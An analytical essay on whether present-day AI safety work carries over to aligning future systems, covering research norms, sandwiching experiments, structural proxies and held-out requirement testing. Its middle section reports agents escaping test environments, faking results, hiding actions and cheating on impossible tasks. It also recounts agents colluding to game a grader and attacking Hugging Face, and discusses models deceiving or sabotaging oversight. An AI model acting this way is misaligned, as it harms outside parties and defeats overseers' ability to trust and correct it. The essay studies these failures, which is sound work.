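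Researchers who want to make a model more capable can measure its performance, change the training and measure again. Alignment researchers can't release a dangerous system to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on safer models, and judge how much it reveals about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

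Scientists in every field make bad judgements, but they usually discover their mistakes later. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to drop the idea. If an AI company wrongly concludes that a system is safe, it may discover its mistake only when the system causes a catastrophe.

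Many studies may together provide less evidence than they seem to if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence favours the conclusion that the model isn't scheming by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1, and the chance of scheming falls below 0.002%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption and are all right or all wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the chance falls only to 25%.

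A company with years of good scores on tests of politeness and fairness could easily make this mistake, because many of those tests rely on a model behaving the same way in use as it does when tested. Bowkis and colleagues still think experiments on current models can be useful. They suggest using tasks that an expert can grade but a layperson can't. Researchers could give laypeople various kinds of help in supervising a model on these tasks, then use the expert's answers to see which kind works.

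### The charge that the work does harm

Present-day safety work may fail to help, and it might also increase the danger. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) examines several ways in which alignment work could backfire. The paper is about alignment in general, but much of what it describes applies more strongly to work on current products, which benefits companies sooner and may do less for the safety of later systems.

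One problem is that safer products are often better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has made models both better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues suggest that it probably made customers more willing to pay for GPT-4, which would have given OpenAI more money to train the next model. A successful product also attracts competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red" and put far more effort into AI products.

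How much harm this does depends on what would have happened anyway. AI companies have strong reasons to make their chatbots polite and reliable without help from charities or governments. A charity that pays for work a company would have done itself may not speed up AI development much, but it won't make anyone much safer either. Guest and colleagues therefore advise public and charitable funders to look for projects that reduce large-scale risks a lot relative to how much they improve the product. They expect that such projects will sometimes be hard to identify.

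The second problem is a false sense of security. People can think a system is aligned when it isn't. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging the video thought it had succeeded. People can also wrongly assume that an aligned system's successors will be aligned too. If familiar methods keep today's risks very low, the public may see no need for laws covering systems on which those methods won't work. Some companies may even encourage this false sense of security through "safety-washing", safety work done more for appearances than to reduce risk.

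Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney. They think Microsoft could have used existing techniques to make it less blatantly misaligned, and that its failure to do so "may have been good for the world". The chatbot made more people aware of the alignment problem and did little harm. Guest and colleagues recommend that developers say whether a method is likely to work on more capable systems, and that outside auditors check high-risk systems. Those measures could correct the public's impression without exposing users to a misbehaving chatbot, so the example doesn't mean that companies should leave faults in their products as a warning.

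A third problem arises even when people know exactly how risky a system is. Guest and colleagues call it the dangerous valley, and it occurs because a company may receive much of the profit from a system but bear little of the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain 10 by releasing a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe, while society would gain 20 and lose 1,000. The company will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 2%. If safety work reduces the chance from 15% to 5%, the company will release the system, and society can expect a net loss of 30. Critch raises a similar worry about research on reliability.

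The same example shows why the work could be worth doing. If researchers got the chance of catastrophe below 2%, or a regulator could block the release until they did, everyone would be better off. Guest and colleagues are still confident that alignment work can be very beneficial overall if its funders deal with these problems. They describe how the harm could occur but don't estimate its size. Their paper is therefore a reason to choose projects carefully, but it can't show whether present-day safety work has done more harm than good.

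### Failures that now occur in real systems

Some of these arguments depend on what AI systems could do when the arguments were made. Guest and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing systems didn't seem capable of sophisticated deception, and Karnofsky had little to study but the systems he compared to lab mice. Researchers now have many more cases to examine. A May 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these agents had escaped from test environments, invented results and tried to hide what they had done. Bowkis and colleagues also cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and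 GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

A much larger incident followed in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity problems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* recounts that about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models.

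OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. It then invited outsiders to investigate, and Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found a somewhat different motive, which Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) summarises. Some of the problems were impossible, and the agents were looking for ways to make an automated grader accept answers they had reached by cheating. The agents divided the work of learning to exploit the scoring, and the break-in became part of that work.

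The grader's score was a proxy for skill at cybersecurity, which OpenAI wanted to measure, and the agents pursued the score by means that nobody at OpenAI intended. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the behaviour "exactly what has been predicted" in his post on the report, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). The incident weakens the complaint that researchers have nothing relevant to study. When a commenter asked Christiano how he would judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone, he said he would first test whether it was capable of doing so. For a system that was capable enough, he would then measure whether it ever shifted abruptly to new ways of exploiting its reward. The agents seem to have made such a shift when they went from cheating on a test to attacking an outside company.

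The incident is also hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's prediction that language models wouldn't develop agency. He could reply that agents with tools and a shared message board are no longer plain language models, and he did warn that people would overlook the importance of small additions. But he would then be giving up much of his original claim, because researchers can experiment on such agents today.

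His doubts about hidden plotting are a different matter. The investigators could follow much of what happened because the agents wrote it down. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, stalled for a while, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Such a record is evidence of how groups of agents behave, but it can't show whether a more capable system would write down a plan it had reason to conceal. The quoted line also doesn't prove that the agent had any lasting loyalty to the group, since it may only have been following the conversation on the board.

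The investigation ran into something close to the Armstrong problem. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the team spent six days on site and had far too much material to read by hand. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The newsletter Platformer reports that the investigators didn't notice the model lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught it. Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but he expected that future investigators would. The team's findings about the agents' motives are therefore less certain than a summary suggests.

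Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the incidents of six months earlier. She knows the evidence better than almost anyone, but this is a personal judgement that nobody has a way to measure. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and people could still shut them down. Their behaviour is consistent with the worry that capable systems will go to extreme lengths for a badly chosen goal. It doesn't show what they would do with a real chance to take permanent control, or whether methods that prevent such attacks now would work on superhuman systems.

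The incident is a better argument for studying current agents under pressure than for the kind of safety work that Christiano wanted to keep separate from alignment, such as making chatbots more polite. Researchers learned from it because the agents had tools, difficult goals and a chance to cheat, and a test for slurs or stereotypes provides none of these.

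## The case that research norms carry over even when techniques do not

A company that tests its chatbot for slurs has to plan the test, pay for it and delay the release if the results are bad. It would have to do the same with a test for more dangerous behaviour, even though a test for slurs would not have helped OpenAI contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Some writers therefore think present-day safety work helps most by changing what people expect of AI companies.

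Critch's 2020 essay makes a detailed case that research norms carry over even when techniques do not. He scored ten research areas on how much further work in each would help existential safety, and on their educational value, meaning how much someone worried about existential safety would learn from the area.

| Research area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Educational value (out of 10) |
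|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and companies responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for group decisions, such as voting | 7 | 7 |
| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair under some definition | 6 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines work together | 6 | 7 |
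| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems from causing unintended changes while they do a task | 4 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Work out the mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI agents that interact | 2 | 6 |
| Preference learning | Infer what people want in a form that a system can use | 1 | 4 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep systems working when conditions differ from training | 1 | 4 |

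Critch gave robustness and preference learning the lowest scores because companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on both. He also expected such research to lead to earlier releases, which would leave governments less time to agree on AI treaties. He thought companies would use preference learning to model customers just well enough to sell them things or get them to click on advertisements. He was scoring the effects of research that anyone can use, including people with no interest in existential safety, so a low score doesn't mean the research fails technically.

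He thought fairness research was good practice for safety problems that affect the whole world, because it makes computer scientists look at the society around their inventions and turn a value that serves everyone into something a computer can apply. He also hoped fairness could become an argument against reckless releases, because it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say.

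Critch rated accountability higher still. He wrote that in 2020 a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in private, however dangerous. Most pharmaceutical companies, by contrast, may not knowingly develop synthetic viruses unless they have shown that they can handle them safely, and those that qualify must follow standard protocols and submit to outside audits. Nobody would let a company make up its own safety rules just because it didn't plan to release the virus. Critch hoped that researchers who disliked AI products that nobody could explain would come to dislike the companies' secrecy too.

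These are hopes about how researchers will change, and Critch offers little evidence that they are changing. He acknowledges that most fairness researchers don't have existential safety in mind.

### How research supports a demand on companies

Critch uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect on society as a whole. His examples range from "AI technology should be fair" to "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". He wants computer scientists to anticipate such demands and make them legitimate by showing in advance that companies can meet them.

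Suppose legislators want companies to test hiring software for bias before they sell it, and the companies reply that nobody knows how to measure bias. Computer scientists then publish a workable test, and one company uses it and releases its results. Its competitors can still complain about the cost, but they can't easily claim that testing is impossible. If legislators years later want companies to test whether a model can evade human oversight, they will already have a rule about testing before release and officials who enforce it.

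Regulators will still need a way to tell whether a company is evading their demands. A company can easily call a demand unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but less easily if it is one year away. Critch therefore wanted researchers to look 10 to 30 years ahead. He also warned them not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even when doing so would help pass a law.

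A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company doubted that legislators have to wait for research. Makers of medical equipment must document how they develop and check their products, and a regulator can keep a product off the market if it finds the process inadequate. Legislators could require the same of companies that build powerful AI, and doing so would take no new technique. The argument is convincing for records and inspections. But an inspector also has to judge whether a model's test results are good enough, and nobody has a reliable test for a model that hides its intentions.

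Another difficulty is that Critch's theory seems to support some of the research he rated lowest. Christiano pointed out in a comment on Critch's essay that robustness researchers are basically trying to find out whether a property that developers can check for only during training will persist once the system is in use. A rule about testing before release depends on the answer. Another commenter expected most governance demands to be for properties described in ordinary language, such as fairness. Companies would need something close to preference learning to train a system to have such a property, and robustness research to make sure the system kept it in every situation.

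Critch could answer that companies will pay for this research anyway. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for his newsletter, thought much of their disagreement was about incentives. Critch expected existing incentives to produce most of the work on robustness and preferences, and governance to be much harder. Shah was a lot more optimistic about governance. If Shah is right, Critch's scores for fairness and accountability are probably too high relative to his other scores.

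### Small costs and safety culture

Thane Ruthenis thinks that current models reveal very little about AGI, but he has also argued that the AI industry's attitude to safety is crucial. He imagines a method that solves alignment but needs 10% more computing power or is a bit tricky to implement. Companies might ignore it, or promise to use it once their models became dangerous and then misjudge when that was. Ruthenis asks what would be different later if nobody can persuade companies to go to a little trouble for safety now.

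One possible difference is that researchers would have a working method to offer, whereas now they have only warnings. Ruthenis grants that this might make them more credible. But he thinks researchers may have only untidy methods that improve the odds and that developers must adjust for each new design. Perhaps nobody will know in advance which model will be the dangerous one, so developers would have to use these methods on every sufficiently large model without a single lapse.

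Ruthenis called an industry that takes the risk seriously "necessary and sufficient" for survival. A commenter objected that a careful industry would still have to solve alignment, and that computing power would keep getting cheaper until somebody outside the industry could build an unsafe system. On this view, better norms only delay the danger. Ruthenis agreed that the technical work would remain, but expected an industry that took the risk seriously to do it.

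He was writing about the industry's general attitude and didn't claim that rules about bias or toxicity would change it. His argument supports present-day safety work only if companies that get used to paying for one kind of safety become more willing to pay for another.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give a reason to expect research norms to carry over. They borrow from systems safety, the study of how whole organisations prevent accidents. A leak at a chemical plant might start with a faulty valve, but it may also happen because managers cut inspections to stay on schedule and workers learned to ignore an alarm that went off too often. They therefore think it is a mistake to judge every safety project by which particular failure it will prevent. A project can also help by improving safety culture, which they define as the attitudes and beliefs of a system's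 creators towards safety. They quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers safety culture "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents".

Hendrycks and Mazeika think that research can change this culture over time, as safety concerns come to seem normal and early precedents become standards. They also want developers to consider safety early. Engineers designed many of the first internet protocols without security in mind, and the internet is still less secure than it could have been. A 1984 report for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. That estimate is about individual systems, so it is only loosely relevant to the habits of a research field.

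Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that research done now could be useful in a crisis, when, as the economist Milton Friedman wrote, what people do depends on the ideas that are lying around. They suggest that methods for detecting anomalies might by then be simple and reliable enough for governments to include in regulation. A government that had to act within weeks of a disaster would find it much easier to extend a testing rule that companies already followed than to invent one.

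### What has to be true for the norms to carry over

Critch relies mostly on law and professional standards, Ruthenis on companies' willingness to accept costs, and Hendrycks and Mazeika on the attitudes of the people who build the systems. If work on present-day harms is to reduce existential risk in any of these ways, four premises have to hold, at least in part:

1. A norm about visible harms becomes a general habit.
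2. The people and institutions that adopt the norm will also face the larger risk.
3. The content of the norm suits failures that nobody can repeat.
4. The norm survives competition.

The rule "test before release" shows how each of them could fail. Suppose a company adopts the rule after its chatbot embarrasses it by using slurs.

Whether the rule becomes a general habit depends on what the staff think it means. If they think it means finding out how a product could hurt people before anyone uses it, they will probably test a model that can break into computer networks for hacking. Staff who think it only requires a particular set of toxicity tests may run those same tests on the new model, and it may pass. Standards can encourage either reading. Regulators can enforce a fixed list of tests more easily than an attitude, but staff can work through a list without thinking. Critch wrote only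 that concern about unaccountable products "might" turn into concern about unaccountable companies, and he thought automated tools for accountability would still be useful if it didn't.

The premise about people and institutions is more plausible, since some of the companies that sell chatbots also build the most capable models. But the engineers who test a chatbot for slurs may have no say in whether the company trains a more powerful model. A military laboratory that has never sold a chatbot may never have learned the habit. A law could make organisations follow the rule even if they never adopted it voluntarily, provided the law applied to them and somebody enforced it.

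Institutions can also learn the wrong lesson. Daniel Filan, in another comment on Critch's essay, objected that Critch seemed to treat demands for accountability as good by default. Companies sometimes capture their regulator, which is then lenient with them and strict with newcomers. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raises a similar suspicion about AI executives who call for regulation. It compares them to people who profit from bringing fire and also want the public to trust them as firefighters. If the largest companies choose the tests, "test before release" could keep out small competitors without making anyone safer.

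Critch answered with the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. He values it, despite its faults, because it started governments deciding what technology companies may do with people's information. Governments can now improve the rules without first arguing about whether to have any. Filan accepted that existential safety would probably benefit if more people could make demands of AI companies, since insiders may be biased about how dangerous their own technology is. But he thought the details of the rules mattered a great deal, and Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

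The norm "test before release" fits existential risk badly if companies apply it as they do to slurs, where a company that misses some can apologise and correct the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who measure reliability in "nines", point out that nobody can tolerate an existential failure even once, so developers have to keep making such failures rarer. A success probability of p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, which gives two for 99% and three for 99.9%. If testing makes each release 99% likely to avoid a catastrophe, and the releases are independent, the chance of getting through 100 releases without one is only about 37%. With three nines it is about 90%.

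A test may also cover too few cases. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation will be safe a million times because it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting, when conditions keep changing. For a million operations to have even a 55% chance of all being safe, each must have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe, which no company could establish by running a few thousand prompts.

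The rule's timing is also a problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a company could follow "test before release" exactly and still cause such an incident. The rules for dangerous viruses are a better model, because they apply inside the laboratory. Under similar rules, an AI company would have to look for danger before it gave a model internet access or let staff rely on it, and make sure that the test itself was safe. The principle behind the rule, that a company should have evidence of safety before it takes a risk, carries over well. But the rule itself needs rewriting, and a company that has only tested finished products may not see why.

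Competition is probably the hardest condition to meet. A week of testing for slurs is a small sacrifice for a company, and a more polite chatbot may even sell better. If a company finds that its model can deceive its supervisors, it may have to delay the release for months while a rival goes ahead. A company that refuses a small sacrifice now will probably refuse a large one later, but one that makes the small sacrifice may still refuse the large one. Ruthenis's argument is therefore stronger as a warning than as a source of hope. He expected carefulness to decay as organisations became corrupt and people's values drifted.

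Laws can help because they impose the same delay on every company within a country, but they do less about rivals abroad. Hendrycks and his co-author raise this problem about methods for making AI systems averse to gaining power, asking what military would want such a system unless other countries agreed to the same limits. Critch thinks interpretability research might help here. If rival companies or governments could understand each other's AI systems, they could cooperate more easily and might agree on treaties. He suggests this may be the most important use of interpretability. This use would require methods that work on a rival's system, and the rival would have to allow the inspection.

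### Objections to the argument

Safety norms tend to form where failures are frequent and visible. When a chatbot insults customers, they complain, and the company can count the complaints to see whether a fix worked. Nobody can learn about human extinction this way. A company that has become careful about insults may have learned only to respond to complaints, and it may get none about a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

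Hendrycks and Mazeika can reply that other industries, besides responding to complaints, look for hazards in advance, use several layers of protection in case one fails, and add fail-safes that limit the damage. People can also learn about larger failures from smaller ones, as they have from the attack on Hugging Face. This reply is good for dangers that grow gradually or produce near misses, but much weaker for a system that behaves well until it can take control, because that system might not produce a near miss.

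Another objection is that "safety" may come to mean inoffensiveness. A company could truthfully announce that its model had passed every safety test when the tests covered only rude or biased language. Besides the backlash that Christiano feared, this could leave the public with no clear word for the larger danger. "Safety" already describes that danger poorly. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), Critch says safety usually means preventing acute risks, where something happens in a particular place and causes harm. He thinks people need to get past that concept to discuss risks to society as a whole.

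Critch's term "existential safety" helps researchers avoid misunderstanding each other, but it won't stop marketing departments from using the broader term "safety". A testing rule could address this more directly by requiring companies to list which harms they tested for and which they didn't. A customer could then see that a chatbot marketed as "safe" had never been tested for whether it would evade oversight.

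Companies may also use success with easy norms to excuse neglect of hard ones. A company could publish 200 pages on bias and toxicity and one paragraph on loss of control, and many readers would assume from the length that it had been thorough. Its safety staff might have spent the year on those 200 pages. Ruthenis warns that compulsory oversight is useless if the safety committees are made up of yes-men.

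The reply that best fits Critch's argument is that a company that meets one demand weakens its excuses for not meeting others. Once it has published 200 pages on bias, it can hardly claim that it can't test its models or that all its results must stay secret. Critics can then ask why the report has only a short paragraph on loss of control. They are more likely to get an answer if researchers have already developed the missing tests and a regulator can delay the release until the company runs them. Without that pressure, the company could keep publishing long reports about the problems it finds easiest.

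## How to judge whether a present-day problem stands in for alignment

Researchers can describe work on even the easiest safety problems as practice for harder ones, but nobody can yet test that claim by aligning a superhuman system and seeing which practice helped. Researchers therefore have to choose problems by what they can find out now, such as who can judge a model's answers, what causes its failures, and whether it meets demands that its developers left out of training.

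### Tasks on which a model may know more than its judges

Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 that researchers look for tasks on which an existing model might have more knowledge than the people judging it. In her example, GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably give a sick person better medical advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it had learned to continue text, so it tended to write what a random internet user might have written. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had.

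Cotra thought this was a small version of the long-term problem, because people will eventually have to supervise systems that are more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything. The task has to be "fuzzy", meaning that no simple program can score the answers. Go doesn't qualify, even though AlphaGo Zero plays it better than any human, because the rules determine who wins and training needs no human judgement. Cotra also excluded projects that only make a model bigger, since these add ability without showing anyone how to direct it.

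She considered the objection that researchers should simply train models never to do certain bad things, such as using racist slurs. She wanted more of that work, but didn't think it had any special relevance to existential risk. Most of it doesn't involve tasks that people find hard to supervise. It also had a larger academic field than alignment did, and companies have to do it because customers won't buy a product that is too unreliable.

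A commenter asked about toxic language, which is a case in between. A model doesn't need superhuman knowledge to avoid it, but somebody still has to get the model to use the knowledge it has. Work on this problem can show whether developers can change a model's behaviour, but not whether they could do so if they couldn't recognise the bad behaviour themselves.

### Sandwiching experiments

Cotra's main suggestion for experiments was "sandwiching", which places a model between people who are better than it at a task and people who are worse. In one of her examples, people fluent in English and French first train a model to translate. Researchers then try to get equally good translations using only people who know one of the languages and have a dictionary for the other. To help these people, other models might explain difficult terms, the researchers might split the task into small pieces,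 or the translating model might justify its choices in simpler words. The researchers can judge the result by comparing it with the model the fluent speakers trained.

The comparison works only if no expertise gets into the second half of the experiment. One commenter wanted the training in that half to exclude the experts entirely, along with any data they had produced. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more.

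The closest earlier work was a 2020 project at OpenAI, led by Christiano, that used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than its human examples, which the posters had written, but it had hardly gone beyond human judgement, because the raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one. The project also had a proxy objective, the reward model's score. When the team optimised too hard for it, the summaries became repetitive and strange, and the team had to penalise the model for straying too far from human writing.

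In a simple sandwiching experiment in 2022, Sam Bowman and colleagues gave non-experts multiple-choice questions, some from exams in many academic subjects and some about a long story they had too little time to read. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested using time pressure in this way to turn capable people into non-experts. The participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. They did substantially better with it than alone, and better than the model alone. This is encouraging, but the model had no incentive to mislead them, and people may do much worse with one that does.

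Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a harder case in 2024, in which two models argued for opposing answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This is better evidence about misleading models, because one of the two was always arguing for something false. But both models were assigned their sides, and a judge who knows that one of two speakers must be wrong is in a better position than someone listening to a single confident adviser.

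Some of Cotra's commenters doubted that the approach would get very far. One compared it to a business owner who knows roughly what a contract should achieve but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. People have had this problem for centuries, and the commenter thought that an owner who was also a legal expert would still usually get a much better contract. The same commenter warned that any project that judges its own success by human feedback will tend to produce answers that look good without being good. Sandwiching partly deals with this, because the experts can catch answers that fool only laypeople, though not answers that fool experts too.

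Another commenter wondered whether GPT-3 had any medical knowledge to draw out. It might have learned so many true and false statements about illness that it couldn't tell them apart. If so, laypeople would fail to get good advice from it however well they supervised it. Researchers can test for this by checking whether experts get good advice from the same model, but success wouldn't settle the question, because the experts may have taught the model something new while training it.

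Sandwiching has a mixed reputation in 2026. Bowkis and colleagues still recommend the basic design. Another 2026 survey of approaches to alignment has a joking "RIP" after the name of scalable oversight, the wider field of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Sandwiching does need experts who know better than the model, and they become harder to find as models improve. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no such experts to check the model that helped them read the agents' messages.

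Cotra suggested two checks for a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could give ordinary people and top analysts the same AI help and see whether both groups trained equally good models. They could also wait a year and see which stocks went up. She saw no particular reason why a method that had worked for people at several levels of ability would stop working when a model became slightly better than the best of them. Karnofsky's King Lear problem is one possible reason, because a model might change its behaviour once nobody can check it. Cotra admitted that her projects weren't designed to catch this kind of treachery, but she expected milder forms to show up earlier, when researchers would still have time to study them.

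### Problems with the same cause

In *Structural Proxies*, a 2026 post, Raymond Douglas focuses on the cause of a failure instead of the ability of its judges. He recommends looking for problems that already occur naturally in AI systems and come from the same dynamics as a future problem, even if the two look quite different. For example, rust on a bicycle chain is a reasonable stand-in for rust in a bridge cable because the chemistry is the same. A flat tyre is a poor stand-in because it has a different cause, even though it can also lead to an accident.

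This differs from the model organisms Karnofsky wanted, although Douglas thinks his own idea may be a special case of them. Researchers who build a model organism usually start from a behaviour, such as deception, and then struggle to tell whether their artificial case resembles what would happen by itself. Douglas would have them start from a process instead, such as a model learning the wrong lesson from its training, and look for places where it already happens.

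One of Douglas's examples is adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave properly when somebody has chosen the input to make it fail. A tiny change to a photograph can make an image model misidentify an animal that any person would still recognise. Some altered images fool many different models, so the models seem to process images in a similar way that differs from how people do. People usually treat such attacks on language models as a misuse problem, in which an outsider tricks an otherwise well-behaved model. Douglas suspects that the attacks may instead show what the model has really learned, and that its good test scores reflect only superficial behaviour.

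Image models that can be deliberately fooled stand in here for the future problem of value generalisation, which is whether a system that has learned good values from examples will apply them as its designers would in situations the examples didn't cover. In both cases, the system has learned something close to what its designers wanted, and the difference causes the trouble. Douglas would be a fair bit more optimistic about alignment if researchers found a way to train an image model that classified everything as a person would, even when somebody was trying hard to fool it.

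His proposal also separates projects that most people would group together. A company can block many attacks by adding a small classifier that screens the model's inputs. This may prevent a lot of misuse, but it doesn't correct what the model has mistakenly learned to do, so the project is useless as a stand-in. It is much more relevant to study why the attacks work, or to train models that can be fooled only by inputs that would also confuse a person, even if this work does less for this year's product.

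The link between altered photographs and values is still a conjecture. Douglas mentions that image models may differ from people because they learn from still pictures, whereas people see things move. Some altered images even fool people who see them for only a fraction of a second. If still pictures are the main cause, researchers might fix the problem by training on video and learn almost nothing about values. The two problems would then have a similar form but different causes, which his test is supposed to rule out.

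His other example is eliciting latent knowledge, a problem posed by the Alignment Research Center. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and has detected that a tank is full, although a broken sensor shows it as empty. The operator trusts the sensor. When the operator asks about the tank, the designers want the system to report that it is full. But the system may have learned to predict what the operator would believe, in which case it answers that the tank is empty. The Center calls a system that reports what it knows a direct translator, and one that predicts the operator's beliefs a human simulator. Training examples can't easily separate the two, because people write the examples using their own beliefs, which a human simulator matches perfectly.

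Douglas thinks faithfulness is the best present-day stand-in for this. A model's answer is faithful if it comes from the internal process it appears to report. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation cites low income. The applicant's income may well have been too low, so the explanation could be true but unfaithful.

Researchers can already find representations of the world inside models. Models often repeat common misconceptions, sometimes more often as they get bigger, and they echo the user's beliefs. With training, they can describe some of their own internal computations fairly accurately. Douglas warns against settling for consistency, which many researchers pursue for other reasons. A model that gives every user the same account of the tank is consistent, but its account may reflect the operator's picture of the world.

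The shared cause is more plausible here than with altered photographs, because a model that echoes its user already uses a crude version of the human simulator's strategy. Researchers could also combine the idea with sandwiching, by having laypeople train a model on questions that experts can answer and then checking whether it gives the experts' answers or the laypeople's mistakes. This wouldn't test the model on questions nobody can answer, which matter most for a superhuman system.

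Douglas accepts that his approach works only if the mechanisms behind today's problems persist in future systems. If Ruthenis is right that current models are the wrong kind of system, none of their problems will share a cause with those of future systems. Future systems may also have problems with no present-day equivalent. Douglas therefore advises planning for problems to scale better than solutions, so a method's failure on today's models should worry people more than its success should reassure them.

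### Testing on requirements that the developers held back

A stand-in problem is useful only if success on it extends to something else. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose measuring this by keeping whole requirements out of a model's training, in addition to the individual test examples that machine-learning researchers routinely keep out.

A requirement has three parts. A loss function scores how badly the model does on an example, from 0 to 1. A distribution specifies which examples the requirement covers and how often each occurs. A threshold sets the highest acceptable average loss. For a customer-service chatbot, the loss could be 1 for a reply that insults the customer and 0 otherwise, the distribution could be conversations with angry customers, and the threshold could be 0.01, or one insult per hundred replies. The paper's word for such a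 requirement is "proxy", but a requirement is different from a stand-in problem and includes more than a proxy objective.

Let T be the full population of requirements, including how likely a tester is to draw each one. Write r for the model's average loss on a requirement and τ for that requirement's threshold. The objective of what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call Aligned-PAC learning is to make this probability as small as possible:

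P(r > τ), for a requirement drawn at random from T

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", an older framework for analyzing how many examples a learner needs under a single loss and distribution. In the new objective, a model gains nothing by doing better on a requirement it already meets. The paper's main example is self-driving cars. Suppose a company trains two models to imitate human drivers, and one predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better but is much worse at avoiding hazards. Its average score may still be higher because hazards are rare. The new objective sets separate requirements, so good lane-keeping can't make up for hitting a pedestrian.

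To measure how far success extends, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the size of each violation. If the model meets a requirement, the violation is 0. If it doesn't, the violation is (r − τ)². A chatbot that insults 31% of angry customers exceeds its threshold of 0.01 by 0.30, for a violation of 0.09. Let R(T) be the average violation over the whole population, and R(T_train) the average over the requirements used in training. The misalignment gap is then:

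G = R(T) − R(T_train)

If a model's average violation is 0.02 on its training requirements and 0.22 on the whole population of requirements, the gap is 0.20, and its training record makes it look much better than it is. A tester has to find both a small gap and a small average violation in training, because a model that averages 0.22 on both sets of requirements has no gap but still performs badly.

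By the paper's Theorem 1, a tester can estimate the gap to within an error ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, by measuring the violation on both fresh and training requirements. The tester draws N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε examples for each, rounding both up. The tester also makes N draws from the training requirements, which may repeat a requirement, with k new examples each time. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, N is 8 ln(80)/0.01 ≈ 3,505.6, which rounds up to 3,506, and k is 10. Each set of draws therefore takes 35,060 examples, for a total of 70,120.

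Even that gives a rough answer. A chatbot that exceeded every threshold by 0.30 would have an average violation of 0.09, which is smaller than the permitted error. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a more efficient method that checks many requirements roughly and a few precisely. With this method, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many examples, instead of a thousand times. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

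A tester who needs only a pass or a fail can use much less data. Suppose the tester draws 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in all, and passes the model only if its average loss on each requirement's examples is within the threshold. A model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than a tenth of all requirements in the population then has at most a 5% chance of passing. A good model may still fail by chance. For a catastrophic risk, a tenth is far too many. To have the same confidence that such violations affect no more than one requirement in a million, the tester would have to draw almost 6 million requirements.

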